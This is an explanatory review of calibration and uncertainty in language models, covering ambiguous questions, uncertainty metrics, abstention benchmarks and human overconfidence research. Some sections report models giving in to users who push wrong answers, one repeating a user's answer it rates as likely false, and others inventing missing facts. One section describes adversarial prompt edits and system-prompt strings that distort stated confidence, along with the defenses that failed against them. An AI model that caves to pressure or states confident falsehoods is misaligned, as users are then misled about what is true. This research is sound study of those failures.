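| Reason | Example | Sampled answers | Chance of being right | Useful action |
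|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | "When did the British version of The Office end?", put to a model that doesn't know | Usually varied | Low | Look it up or abstain |
| Several acceptable answers | "Name an actor in the American version of The Office." | Varied | High | Give any of them |
| Input ambiguity | "When did The Office end?" | All the same, if the model always assumes one version | At most the share of askers who mean that version | Ask which version, or give both dates |

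Variation among a model's answers is a good warning sign only for missing knowledge. It wrongly suggests a problem when several answers are acceptable, and it fails to reveal ambiguity when the model always picks the same reading of a question.

Many researchers use an older distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the model knew everything relevant. Input ambiguity fits this distinction badly because asking the user what they meant will remove it, even though more knowledge won't. The word "ambiguity" also causes confusion because some papers use it for questions with several readings and others for questions with several acceptable answers.

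In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) divide uncertainty into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and the randomness of sampling. They suggest clarifying questions for the first, retrieval or more training data for the second, and different sampling settings for the third. But they measure input ambiguity by rewording a question five times without changing its meaning and checking whether the answers differ, which measures sensitivity to wording. A model that assumed the same reading of an ambiguous question all five times would get an ambiguity score of zero.

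### The same question in three versions

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared the three kinds of uncertainty while keeping the topic the same. They started with questions that have several correct answers and had GPT-5 write three versions of each. The clear version has only one right answer, the open version accepts any one of several, and the ambiguous version leaves out a detail needed to answer. People checked and edited the questions, which left 539 triplets. The researchers then tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models: GPT-4.1, two Llama models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

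Their main metric is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Discard a model's answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and plot the accuracy of those that remain. Let $A_{\text{conf}}$ be the area under this curve, $A_{\text{random}}$ the area when answers are discarded in random order, and $A_{\text{best}}$ the area when every wrong answer goes first. Then

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{conf}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

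A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. Goloburda and colleagues discarded up to 75% of the answers. The table shows PRR averaged over the five models for five of the measures.

| Measure | Clear questions | Open questions | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
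| Token probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. Semantic density measures how much of the probability lies on answers close in meaning to the one given. On average, all 16 measures ranked answers less well on the open questions and on the mixture of open and clear questions than on the clear questions alone.

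Token probability and agreement between sampled answers both fail on ambiguous questions because they measure how the model divides its probability between the readings, not how often askers intend each one. If a model assumes the American version 98% of the time and is 97% sure of its date, it gives "2013" a probability of about 95%, and ten sampled answers will nearly all match. In the plots for Gemma, uncertainty was lower for ambiguous questions that the model answered than for ordinary wrong answers.

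Open questions have the opposite effect, making confidence scores too low. If a model spreads its probability evenly over five acceptable answers, each gets only 20% and the samples disagree, even though all of them are right. Raising or lowering all the scores therefore can't fix both problems.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) also found that the spread of a model's answers is a poor indicator of ambiguity. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy, a measure of this spread, separated ambiguous from clear questions in the AmbigQA dataset with an AUROC of only 0.54. The model's internal activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, so the model seems to have some information about ambiguity that doesn't show in its answers.

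### How much the drop proves

Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so the results above don't measure calibration.

The marking rule also matters. Replies to ambiguous questions counted as right only if they asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer, which is the strictest rule in the earlier table. This is fair when a question mentions only "that building" and any guess is almost certainly wrong, but less fair when the asker's meaning is easy to guess. In an example the researchers gave GPT-5, the names of three European football competitions became "all three of those tournaments", but the answer, Juventus, is still a sensible guess. The human checkers were supposed to make sure that each ambiguous question needed clarification, but some may still have been guessable.

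The five models almost never asked for clarification. Three of them, including GPT-4.1, answered every ambiguous question, and the highest rate of asking was 3.5%. But the prompt required a short answer with no extra text, so these rates are weak evidence of what the models would do in an ordinary conversation.

GPT-4.1 accounts for more than half of the average drop in PRR for stated confidence. Its PRR fell from 0.855 on clear questions to 0.305 on the mixture, while Gemma's fell only from 0.437 to 0.415. GPT-4.1 made just 28 mistakes on the clear questions, so its 0.855 is based on very few errors. On the mixture it gave 567 wrong answers, 539 of them because the question was ambiguous. The first score therefore measures how well GPT-4.1 spots its own rare factual errors, while the second mainly measures an almost unrelated ability, reporting lower confidence when a question is unclear.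 GPT-4.1 was very good at spotting its factual errors but poor at lowering its confidence on unclear questions, though still better than chance.

The averages for open questions also hide differences between models. When questions had several acceptable answers, the PRR of token probability fell sharply for Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.707 to 0.206, but rose slightly for Qwen, from 0.539 to 0.550.

### Why a spread of answers can't be interpreted

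Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why measures that work on clear questions fail on open ones. They study questions with several valid answers that no clarification would narrow down, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers and $p$ the model's. The model's expected log loss splits into two parts:

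$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y) \;=\; H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures how spread out the true answers are, which no model can reduce. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and Tomov and colleagues treat it as the model's error.

When only one answer $y^*$ is right, the entropy is zero and the error is $-\log p(y^*)$. If a model gives no answer more than 40%, the right answer gets at most 40%, so the error is at least $-\log 0.4$, or about 0.92. A wide spread of answers therefore guarantees a large error. The error can also be large when the spread is narrow, since the model may be sure of a wrong answer. But a model with a low average loss can't make that mistake often, so its error is usually small when the spread is narrow.

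These guarantees no longer hold when a question has several valid answers. If a model gives two answers 50% each and the true distribution is also 50–50, its error is zero. If only one of the answers is valid, its error is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish them.

The argument extends to any number of answers $K$. The model gives its least likely answer a probability of at most $1/K$. If that answer is the only valid one, the error is at least $\log K$, but if the true distribution equals the model's, the error is zero. Combining several models doesn't remove the problem. Three models that are each certain of a different answer disagree completely, yet their average is exactly right if the true distribution is split evenly among those answers.

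Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution of answers to a question from how often Wikipedia supports each one. For the parts of the "fire triangle", for example, they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen. They checked how often a measure of uncertainty gave the higher score to whichever of two questions had the larger error, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 across six models on TriviaQA, where each question has one answer. It scored 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA\*, whose questions have several answers, and 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA\*. The researchers' description, "near-random", fits the MAQA\* results better than the AmbigQA\* results.

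This notion of error differs from the chance that an answer is wrong. A model that always names oxygen as part of the fire triangle is right every time and could be perfectly calibrated at 100% confidence. Tomov and colleagues would still assign it a large error, because its probabilities are far from Wikipedia's. The open questions of Goloburda and colleagues are a better test for someone who wants to know whether an answer is right, because any valid answer counts as correct.

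The proof also covers only measures calculated from the model's answer probabilities, so it does not rule out methods that use other information, such as an estimate of whether the question is ambiguous.

### Predicting ambiguity to predict errors

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried this by training a small network to estimate the probability $\hat a$ that a question is ambiguous. They also trained two error predictors, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones, and combined their scores:

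$$\text{error score} = (1-\hat a)\,E_{\text{clear}} + \hat a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

The table shows PRRs for Qwen3-14B. "True labels" means that the researchers replaced $\hat a$ with the dataset's own label for each question.

| Dataset and uncertainty measure | Without ambiguity | With predicted ambiguity | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
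| AmbigQA, six measures combined | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, six measures combined | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Predicted ambiguity improved error prediction in all four rows, by a lot for semantic entropy alone but only slightly for the six measures combined. For semantic entropy, it helped more than the true labels did, even though the network predicted ambiguity only moderately well (AUROCs of about 0.7 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA). Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label.

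Another explanation is that the network's ambiguity predictions reflect general signs of error. On TriviaQA, one of the six measures had a PRR of 0.204, which rose to 0.568 with predicted ambiguity but fell to 0.196 with the true labels. Such a large gain probably has little to do with ambiguity. TriviaQA's labels came from another language model, so label noise may explain part of the difference. On AmbigQA, which people labelled, the gains with true labels are smaller but are better evidence that knowing about ambiguity helps.

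This study marks an answer as right if it fits any plausible reading. Asked how many levels Pac-Man has, a model could say 256 (the total) or 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising). An error predictor based on semantic entropy alone gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong, and adding predicted ambiguity lowered this to 0.0%. The lower estimate is better if both numbers count as right, but worse for a user who wanted the number the model didn't give. Better error prediction of this kind therefore doesn't solve the problem of the model that always answers "2013".

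### Comparing readings instead of answers

A more direct approach is to have a model list what a question could mean. In earlier methods, the model also answers the question under each clarification, and the researchers compare the answers. If $C$ is the clarification, $Y$ the answer and $x$ the question, the total uncertainty splits into

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y;C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[H(Y \mid x, c)\bigr]$$

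The mutual information $I(Y;C \mid x)$ is the uncertainty that clarification removes, and the other term is the uncertainty that remains. For the question about The Office, a model that always assumes the American version shows no uncertainty when asked directly. Asking about each version separately reveals the ambiguity, because the model gives two different dates. If the versions are equally likely, the mutual information is $\log 2$, or 0.69, and no uncertainty remains after clarification.

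Nahum and colleagues argue that the answers are unnecessary and can mislead. A model that knows only one of the dates might give it for both versions, which would hide the ambiguity. It might also answer two rewordings of the same clarification differently, which would make the question look ambiguous when it isn't. They therefore have the model list clarifications, merge those with the same meaning, estimate how plausible each reading is, and calculate the entropy of the readings directly.

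The tests covered factual questions, questions about images, and requests to write database queries, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and a 90-billion-parameter Llama. The method's average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 63.3%, compared with 60.9% for the best alternative that also generates answers. Nearly all of this gain came from images and database queries. On factual questions, the averages were 67.0% and 66.7%. Asking the models directly how ambiguous a question was gives an average of about 58%, calculated in the same way.

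These AUROCs are low, so a model that used this method to decide when to ask for clarification would often ask unnecessarily and would miss many ambiguous questions. The method more clearly saves computation, since skipping the answers cut the output by a factor of 4 to 26. It also flags questions whose readings all lead to the same answer. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could mean height measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip of the spire, but if the same building is tallest by both measures, the asker may not care which was meant.

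Estimates of how plausible each reading is could also make a model's confidence more accurate. If a model thinks there is a 60% chance that the asker means the American version and is 95% sure of that version's date, multiplying the two gives a 57% chance that the asker gets the right answer, assuming the other readings have different dates. Nahum and colleagues used these plausibility estimates only to detect ambiguity, so it remains unclear whether they match what people mean.

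Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, try to find which phrase makes a question ambiguous, so that a model can ask about that phrase. In one of their examples, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. He could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or the side of a river.

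Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial bank. The uncertainty about the answer is 0.56. Clarifying a phrase removes 0.22 of this if it is done first, but 0.35 if the other phrase is already clear. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly, averages these two amounts, so each phrase gets 0.28 and together they account for the full 0.56.

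The method samples the clarifications of each phrase independently. Lee and colleagues point out that in this example, the riverbank is no longer a plausible reading if the man is a bank robber. Independent sampling still gives the combination of bank robber and riverbank the same weight as if the phrases were unrelated.

### Answering when information is missing

Detecting ambiguity is useful only if the model acts on it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have unclear intent, and others lack essential facts, such as one that asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A reply counted as abstention if it declined to give a definite answer or pointed out what was missing.

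Models were good at abstaining on questions to which nobody knows the answer but poor at abstaining on many underspecified ones. On one medical dataset, they almost never abstained. Larger Llama models abstained about as often as smaller ones. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, often because they invented the missing facts. Giving one of them more tokens to reason with made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

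This is compatible with the finding by Yoon and colleagues that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence. Their result concerns questions with a right answer, and a model can judge its chances well on those yet fail to notice that another question has none. In AbstentionBench, models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped considerably, so part of the problem is that models don't abstain by default.

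These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested slightly newer reasoning models on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know" as an answer. On the harder of two datasets, abstention rates ranged from 17% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 54% for Qwen3-14B. On the easier one, those two models abstained on 31% and 82% of problems.

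The models often seemed to recognize that a problem was unanswerable before answering it anyway. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning of models that had failed to abstain, many could correctly explain why the problem had no answer. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations also distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models know the question is flawed but lack the confidence to say so. The classifier's success is weaker evidence for this than the explanations, because a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. The explanations are also imperfect evidence, because the researchers prompted the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

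### Tests with exactly known probabilities

A model's confidence on an ambiguous question is hard to check because nobody knows how many askers intend each reading. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids a similar problem by inventing small worlds in which every probability can be calculated. The uncertainty there comes from hidden facts rather than several readings, but in both cases the same text fits several situations with different answers.

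In one world, an AI worker may have leaked a secret letter by writing it at a certain position in a file name. Half of all workers do this. Suppose an auditor learns that the secret is one of eight letters and finds one of those eight at that position. If the worker leaked the secret, each of the eight letters had a 1 in 8 chance of appearing there. If not, each had a 1 in 26 chance. The probability of a leak is therefore

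$$\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 76\%$$

Models have to infer the rule from labelled examples. Dai and colleagues compare the models' reported probabilities with the exact ones using the KL divergence, which is zero only for a perfect match. This is stricter than calibration, because a model that always reported the overall rate of leaks would be perfectly calibrated but still score above zero.

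Among 16 models given 25 examples each, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence when predicting whether a paper would be accepted, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest for leaks and for company defaults. More examples didn't always lower divergence. GPT-5.6 Luna's divergence on paper acceptance rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with fifty. For an event with a true probability of 50%, reporting 79% would give roughly the first divergence, and reporting 87% would give roughly the second. Average divergence doesn't show whether a model was too confident or too cautious, and a few extreme probabilities can raise it a lot.

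The same design would work for ambiguous questions. Researchers could decide in advance that 70% of simulated askers mean the American version of The Office and 30% mean the British one. They could then give models examples of what past askers meant and check whether the models' confidence in the answer "2013" is near 70%.

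## Can inputs be chosen to distort confidence?

Yes, small edits to a prompt can lower a model's stated confidence without changing its answer, and a user who pushes a wrong answer can make a model much less accurate without lowering its confidence as much. Direct attacks on confidence have mostly tried to lower it. Confidence in a wrong answer is more dangerous, and most of the evidence on it comes from studies of disagreement and false premises.

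### Average and worst-case calibration

Calibration depends on both the model and the questions, so someone who picks the questions can change it. Humanity's Last Exam has some of this effect because its organizers kept questions that leading models got wrong.

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of its answers to 1,000 questions, and 50 of those questions rest on a false premise.

| Questions | Number | Right | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
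|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 890 | 93.7% | −3.7 |
| False premise | 50 | 10 | 20% | +70 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

Across all 1,000 questions, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But if someone sends it only false-premise questions, it is right 20% of the time at 90% confidence. If half the questions have false premises, the model is overconfident by about 33 percentage points.

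Worst-case calibration is the largest gap over all the question sets $D$ that an attacker could produce:

$$\text{worst-case gap} = \max_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \bigl|\text{conf}_D - \text{acc}_D\bigr|$$

The result depends heavily on $\mathcal{D}$, the collection of sets the attacker can choose from. An attacker with the answer key could pick the 100 questions that the model got wrong, and any model that makes confident mistakes would fail. The measure is informative only when the attacker is constrained, for example by having to preserve a question's meaning.

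### Attacks on stated confidence

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched automatically for prompt changes that lower a model's stated confidence. They mainly attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 and ran smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from medical exams, a set that invites common misconceptions, and a set of true-or-false puzzles. Some attacks made small wording changes, such as synonyms or typos. Others added a string of words to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, so that one string could affect every later question.

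One wording attack lowered average confidence by 5.8 points and another by 7.6. Confidence fell on only 29% and 43% of the questions, respectively, but by about 18 points when it did. The attacks also changed 22% and 42% of the answers that had been right. On the larger models, the average drop in confidence was 4 to 7 points.

The study's headline figure, a 30% reduction in confidence, is the largest drop for any single combination of model, dataset and prompt. On average, the optimized strings lowered confidence by 10.3 points in Llama-3-8B and 1.6 in GPT-3.5, while randomly chosen words about confidence lowered it by less than a point in either model. Optimization therefore mattered for confidence, but it made less difference to answers. Random words changed 45% of Llama's correct answers and optimized strings changed 56%, which suggests that any odd text in Llama's instructions can easily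 change its answers.

Confidence ought to fall when an edit makes a model switch from a right answer to a wrong one, so a fall isn't always a distortion. Obadinma and Zhu also ran a version of one wording attack that rejected any edit that changed the answer. Accuracy therefore stayed the same, but confidence still fell by 9.2 points in Llama-3-8B and 5.0 in GPT-3.5, so the whole drop was distortion. The ordinary version of the attack lowered confidence only slightly more, by 10.2 and 5.1 points.

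An attack that lowers confidence can accidentally improve calibration if the model starts out overconfident. After the attacks, expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 16 of 24 comparisons for GPT-4o but in only 10 of 24 for Llama-3-70B.

Edits that target accuracy come closer to making a model confidently wrong. Obadinma and Zhu gave GPT-3.5 movie reviews that other researchers had altered to cause misclassification. Its accuracy fell from 100% to about 86%, while its stated confidence fell by only 2 to 5 points. A calibrated model's confidence would have fallen by about 14 points, though Obadinma and Zhu describe the small change as robustness. GPT-3.5 had been underconfident on the original reviews, so with the simplest prompt it ended up overconfident by only 4 points.

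In general, stated confidence also changed little when a question was damaged. When the researchers deleted a question's words one by one, starting with the most important, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the question gone. An instruction to report low confidence had a much bigger effect, lowering one model's confidence from about 87% to 37% and another's from about 95% to 66%.

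### Defenses that failed

None of the five defenses Obadinma and Zhu tried was reliable. A filter that blocks improbable text caught 86% to 100% of the affected prompts when the added string was a jumble of words, but fewer than half in eight of nine tests when the string sounded more natural. A commercial-style gibberish detector did no better. GPT-4, used as a filter, caught at most 24% of the affected prompts and flagged up to 19% of clean ones.

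The other two defenses alter the prompt to try to disrupt the attack. One has another model paraphrase the prompt, and the other makes random character changes to several copies and averages the results. Both also changed confidence on prompts that had not been attacked, where paraphrasing lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by up to 21 points.

### Users who disagree

Disagreement is evidence if the person disagreeing is often right, so a model's confidence should sometimes fall. Take a question with two options. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its answer and $q$ the chance that an adviser is right. If the adviser picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

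$$c' = \frac{c\,(1-q)}{c\,(1-q) + (1-c)\,q}$$

A model that is 80% sure should drop to 63% when an adviser who is right 70% of the time contradicts it, and rise to 90% when that adviser agrees. An adviser who guesses at random should have no effect.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with this rule on questions about the latitudes of cities, using token-level confidence and an invented adviser with a stated accuracy. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview all gave opposing advice too much weight relative to supporting advice. They also kept their first answers more often when they could see them. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid it.

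Real users rarely state their accuracy, and their objections mix a stance ("you're wrong") with an alternative answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the two in a test of Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions. The model initially answered 119 correctly, and the table shows how its answers changed after different user replies.

| User's reply | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
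|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 |
| Objects, with no alternative | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer, with no objection | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 15 | 65 |

Some answers change when a model is asked again without any pressure, so asking again provides a baseline. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some earlier tests of whether models give in to users lack this baseline, which makes their results hard to interpret.

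When the user objected to Qwen2.5-7B and stated a wrong answer, the model's stated confidence fell by 17 points, close to the 15-point fall in its accuracy. But confidence also fell by 15 points when the user supplied the right answer, even though accuracy rose by 25, and by 10 points when the user agreed with the model. Its confidence fell mostly because the conversation continued. Most of the other models didn't share this pattern, and Phi-4's confidence rose.

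Tran also measured P(True), the hybrid measure in which a model judges whether its own answer is correct. On answers that switched from right to wrong under pressure, P(True) fell by 0.85. The model repeated the user's answer while rating it unlikely to be true, which looks more like compliance than persuasion. P(True) did move in the right direction, though only on a small set of answers from one model.

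Newer reasoning models are less likely to abandon correct answers under pressure. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged models' correct answers over eight rounds with doubt, rudeness, appeals to experts or the majority, and wrong suggestions. Eight of nine reasoning models were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 averaged 99% accuracy over the rounds, compared with 91% for GPT-4o and 86% for Claude 4.5. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was one of the two most effective tactics against every model.

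The reasoning models' confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones (AUROC 0.57). Li and colleagues tried a defense that puts a model's confidence back into the conversation to help the model hold its position. The defense had worked for ordinary models but failed for the reasoning models, and random confidence values worked better than the real ones.

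### Is token-level confidence harder to distort?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured several kinds of confidence before and after a persuasive objection, in three models on three datasets. Before the objection, token-level confidence (the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities) was better calibrated than stated confidence, with an average ECE of 0.17 against 0.30. The objection raised both ECEs by about 0.11. It raised the ECE of P(True) by 0.06, from 0.28.

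Zhang and colleagues' tests share one model with Tran's, Qwen2.5-7B, and one source of questions, TriviaQA. Zhang and colleagues used various persuasive strategies in their messages, while Tran's messages always included a specific wrong answer. The table shows ECE.

| Measure | Before varied persuasion | After varied persuasion | Before a wrong suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
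| Token-level confidence | 0.241 | 0.334 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Stated confidence | 0.436 | 0.582 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| P(True) | 0.314 | 0.383 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

Only token-level confidence got worse in both experiments. The fall in ECE for stated confidence after a wrong suggestion isn't much of an improvement, because the model was underconfident by about 31 points before the suggestion and 34 after it. Stated confidence did get better at ranking answers, with its AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.73, while the AUROC of token-level confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.63. P(True) stayed at about 0.86 and was clearly the best of the three after the suggestion.

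Token probabilities can also rise when a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B by Zhang and colleagues, this happened in 24% of the conversations where token-level confidence rose after the user objected. A likely explanation is that an answer becomes easier to predict once the user has written it, much as a reasoning model's final answer letter becomes easier to predict once that letter has appeared in its reasoning.

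Obadinma and Zhu's results give no general reason to trust either stated or token-level confidence more under attack. In Llama-3-8B, their attacks lowered stated confidence by an average of 8.8 points and token-level confidence by 0.8, but the search targeted stated confidence. A steady score is also not an advantage if the edits make answers worse.

### False premises and confident falsehoods

A question can also mislead a model by taking something false for granted. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of them with a false presupposition. In five models, confidence in the answer distinguished the two halves at close to chance level, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.58. Asking about the premise directly helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.84.

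*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's own device. The model made up answers to 69% of 110 false-premise questions, 42 to 62 percentage points more than comparable small models did. It declined fewer than 1% of 150 answerable questions. On ordinary factual questions, its confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of accuracy, so users probably can't rely on it to spot invented answers.

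Stronger presuppositions can also make models less accurate on false claims. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), gpt-oss-20b with medium reasoning judged 79% of false claims correctly at the weakest of five levels and 30% at the strongest. Qwen3-32B with reasoning fell from 79% to 53%. To stay as well calibrated as before, gpt-oss-20b would have to lower its average confidence by 49 percentage points in response to phrasing alone. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether its confidence fell at all.

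A confident tone has a similar effect. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) describes experiments by Sakib and colleagues in which small open models accepted false statements more often when the wording sounded certain than when it was hedged.

### Ambiguity built to mislead

Sakib and colleagues also found that false statements worked best when the information was ambiguous. This seems to be about as close as researchers have come to testing adversarial ambiguity, but it concerns whether models accept a falsehood, not whether their confidence is calibrated. Goloburda and colleagues made questions ambiguous on purpose but did not try to steer models towards a wrong reading or measure calibration. A proper test would let an attacker choose the wording, record which reading the asker intends, and compare confidence with accuracy under that reading.

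Some of the result is predictable without an experiment. Suppose 90% of the people who ask when *The Office* ended mean the American version, and a model answers "2013" with 90% confidence. The model is calibrated across all askers, but an attacker who always means the British version gets a wrong answer at 90% confidence. The attacker sends the same text as everyone else, so no confidence score computed from that text can be calibrated for both the attacker and askers as a whole.

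## Do models become overconfident for the same reasons as people?

Models and people may become overconfident for some of the same reasons, but their best-known similarity, the hard-easy effect, is weak evidence of this. Almost any judge whose confidence tracks accuracy imperfectly will show the effect, whatever produces the confidence.

### How people respond to difficulty

A 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff made the hard-easy effect well known. They had already described their experiments in a review, *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976). In the usual design, a person chooses between two answers and gives a probability from 50% to 100% that the choice is right.

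Two of the tasks were close to impossible. People had to tell European children's drawings from Asian ones, or predict from a chart whether a stock would rise or fall. They got 53% and 47% right, and their confidence did not predict which answers were right. A little knowledge helped people tell European handwriting from American. Those who had studied ten labelled samples identified 71% of new samples correctly and were much better calibrated than those who had studied unlabelled ones, who got 51% right.

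Across 16 experiments and sub-experiments, people's accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% and their mean confidence from 65% to 86%. Confidence followed difficulty closely, with a correlation of 0.91 between mean confidence and accuracy, but its range was less than half as wide as that of accuracy, partly because the scale didn't let anyone report less than 50%.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that people were typically right about 60% of the time when they said they were 70% sure of an individual answer, and about 75% of the time when they said 90%. When they said they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, yet they were willing to bet money on those answers.

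Expertise alone didn't improve calibration. Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on psychology questions than on general knowledge questions, and they got 76% right on both. But weather forecasters, who give probabilities every day, were quite well calibrated in the studies Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed.

### More information and a second task

People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four parts. After each part they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Their mean confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%.

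*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people's confidence increased more than their accuracy as they received more information. In one, described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), people who knew college football well predicted the results of games. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the limits on how much information they can use.

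Extra information can even reduce accuracy. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who knew the names of the teams were more confident but less accurate than fans who didn't. They also won less money in a betting experiment, but still believed the names helped them. But when people give a range for an unknown quantity, more information can reduce overconfidence, because their estimates improve and their ranges get wider.

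These results resemble the rise in models' confidence after irrelevant text. However, Oskamp, like Tsai and colleagues, gave people information relevant to the judgement, while the experiments on models mostly added useless or false text.

Evidence about divided attention in people is mixed. In *Manipulation of Working Memory Contents Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Sensitivity in a Concurrent Visual Discrimination Task* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2015), people made visual judgements while keeping other items in mind. When they also had to rearrange those items mentally, their confidence became worse at separating right judgements from wrong ones, although the judgements were no less accurate. In *Resilience of Perceptual Metacognition in a Dual-Task Paradigm* (Konishi, Compain and colleagues, 2020), a second visual task made people less accurate, but their confidence separated right judgements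 from wrong ones about as well as before. These experiments don't establish that distraction makes people overconfident, because they measured this separation rather than whether confidence was too high overall.

### What noise alone predicts

In the early 1990s, studies of how people revise their opinions, which found them too cautious, seemed to contradict studies of calibration, which found them overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that random error could produce both results from the same judgements.

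Let $t$ be the chance that an answer is right and $f$ the stated confidence. Suppose that, over many questions, the two have the same mean $\mu$ and the same spread, with a correlation of $\rho$ below 1. If they are related by a straight line, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid t] = \mu + \rho\,(t-\mu), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t \mid f] = \mu + \rho\,(f-\mu)$$

The left-hand formula gives the average confidence on questions with a given chance of success. Subtracting that chance gives the overconfidence:

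$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid t] - t = (1-\rho)(\mu - t)$$

The judge is overconfident on questions harder than average and underconfident on easier ones, which is the hard-easy effect. With $\mu = 75\%$ and $\rho = 0.6$, its average confidence is 63% on questions with a 55% chance of success and 87% on questions with a 95% chance. Across all questions, the judge is not overconfident on average.

The right-hand formula sorts the same answers by confidence. Answers given 95% confidence are right only 87% of the time, so the judge now looks overconfident at the top of the scale. Opinion-revision studies sorted judgements by objective probability and calibration studies sorted them by stated probability, so they could reach opposite conclusions.

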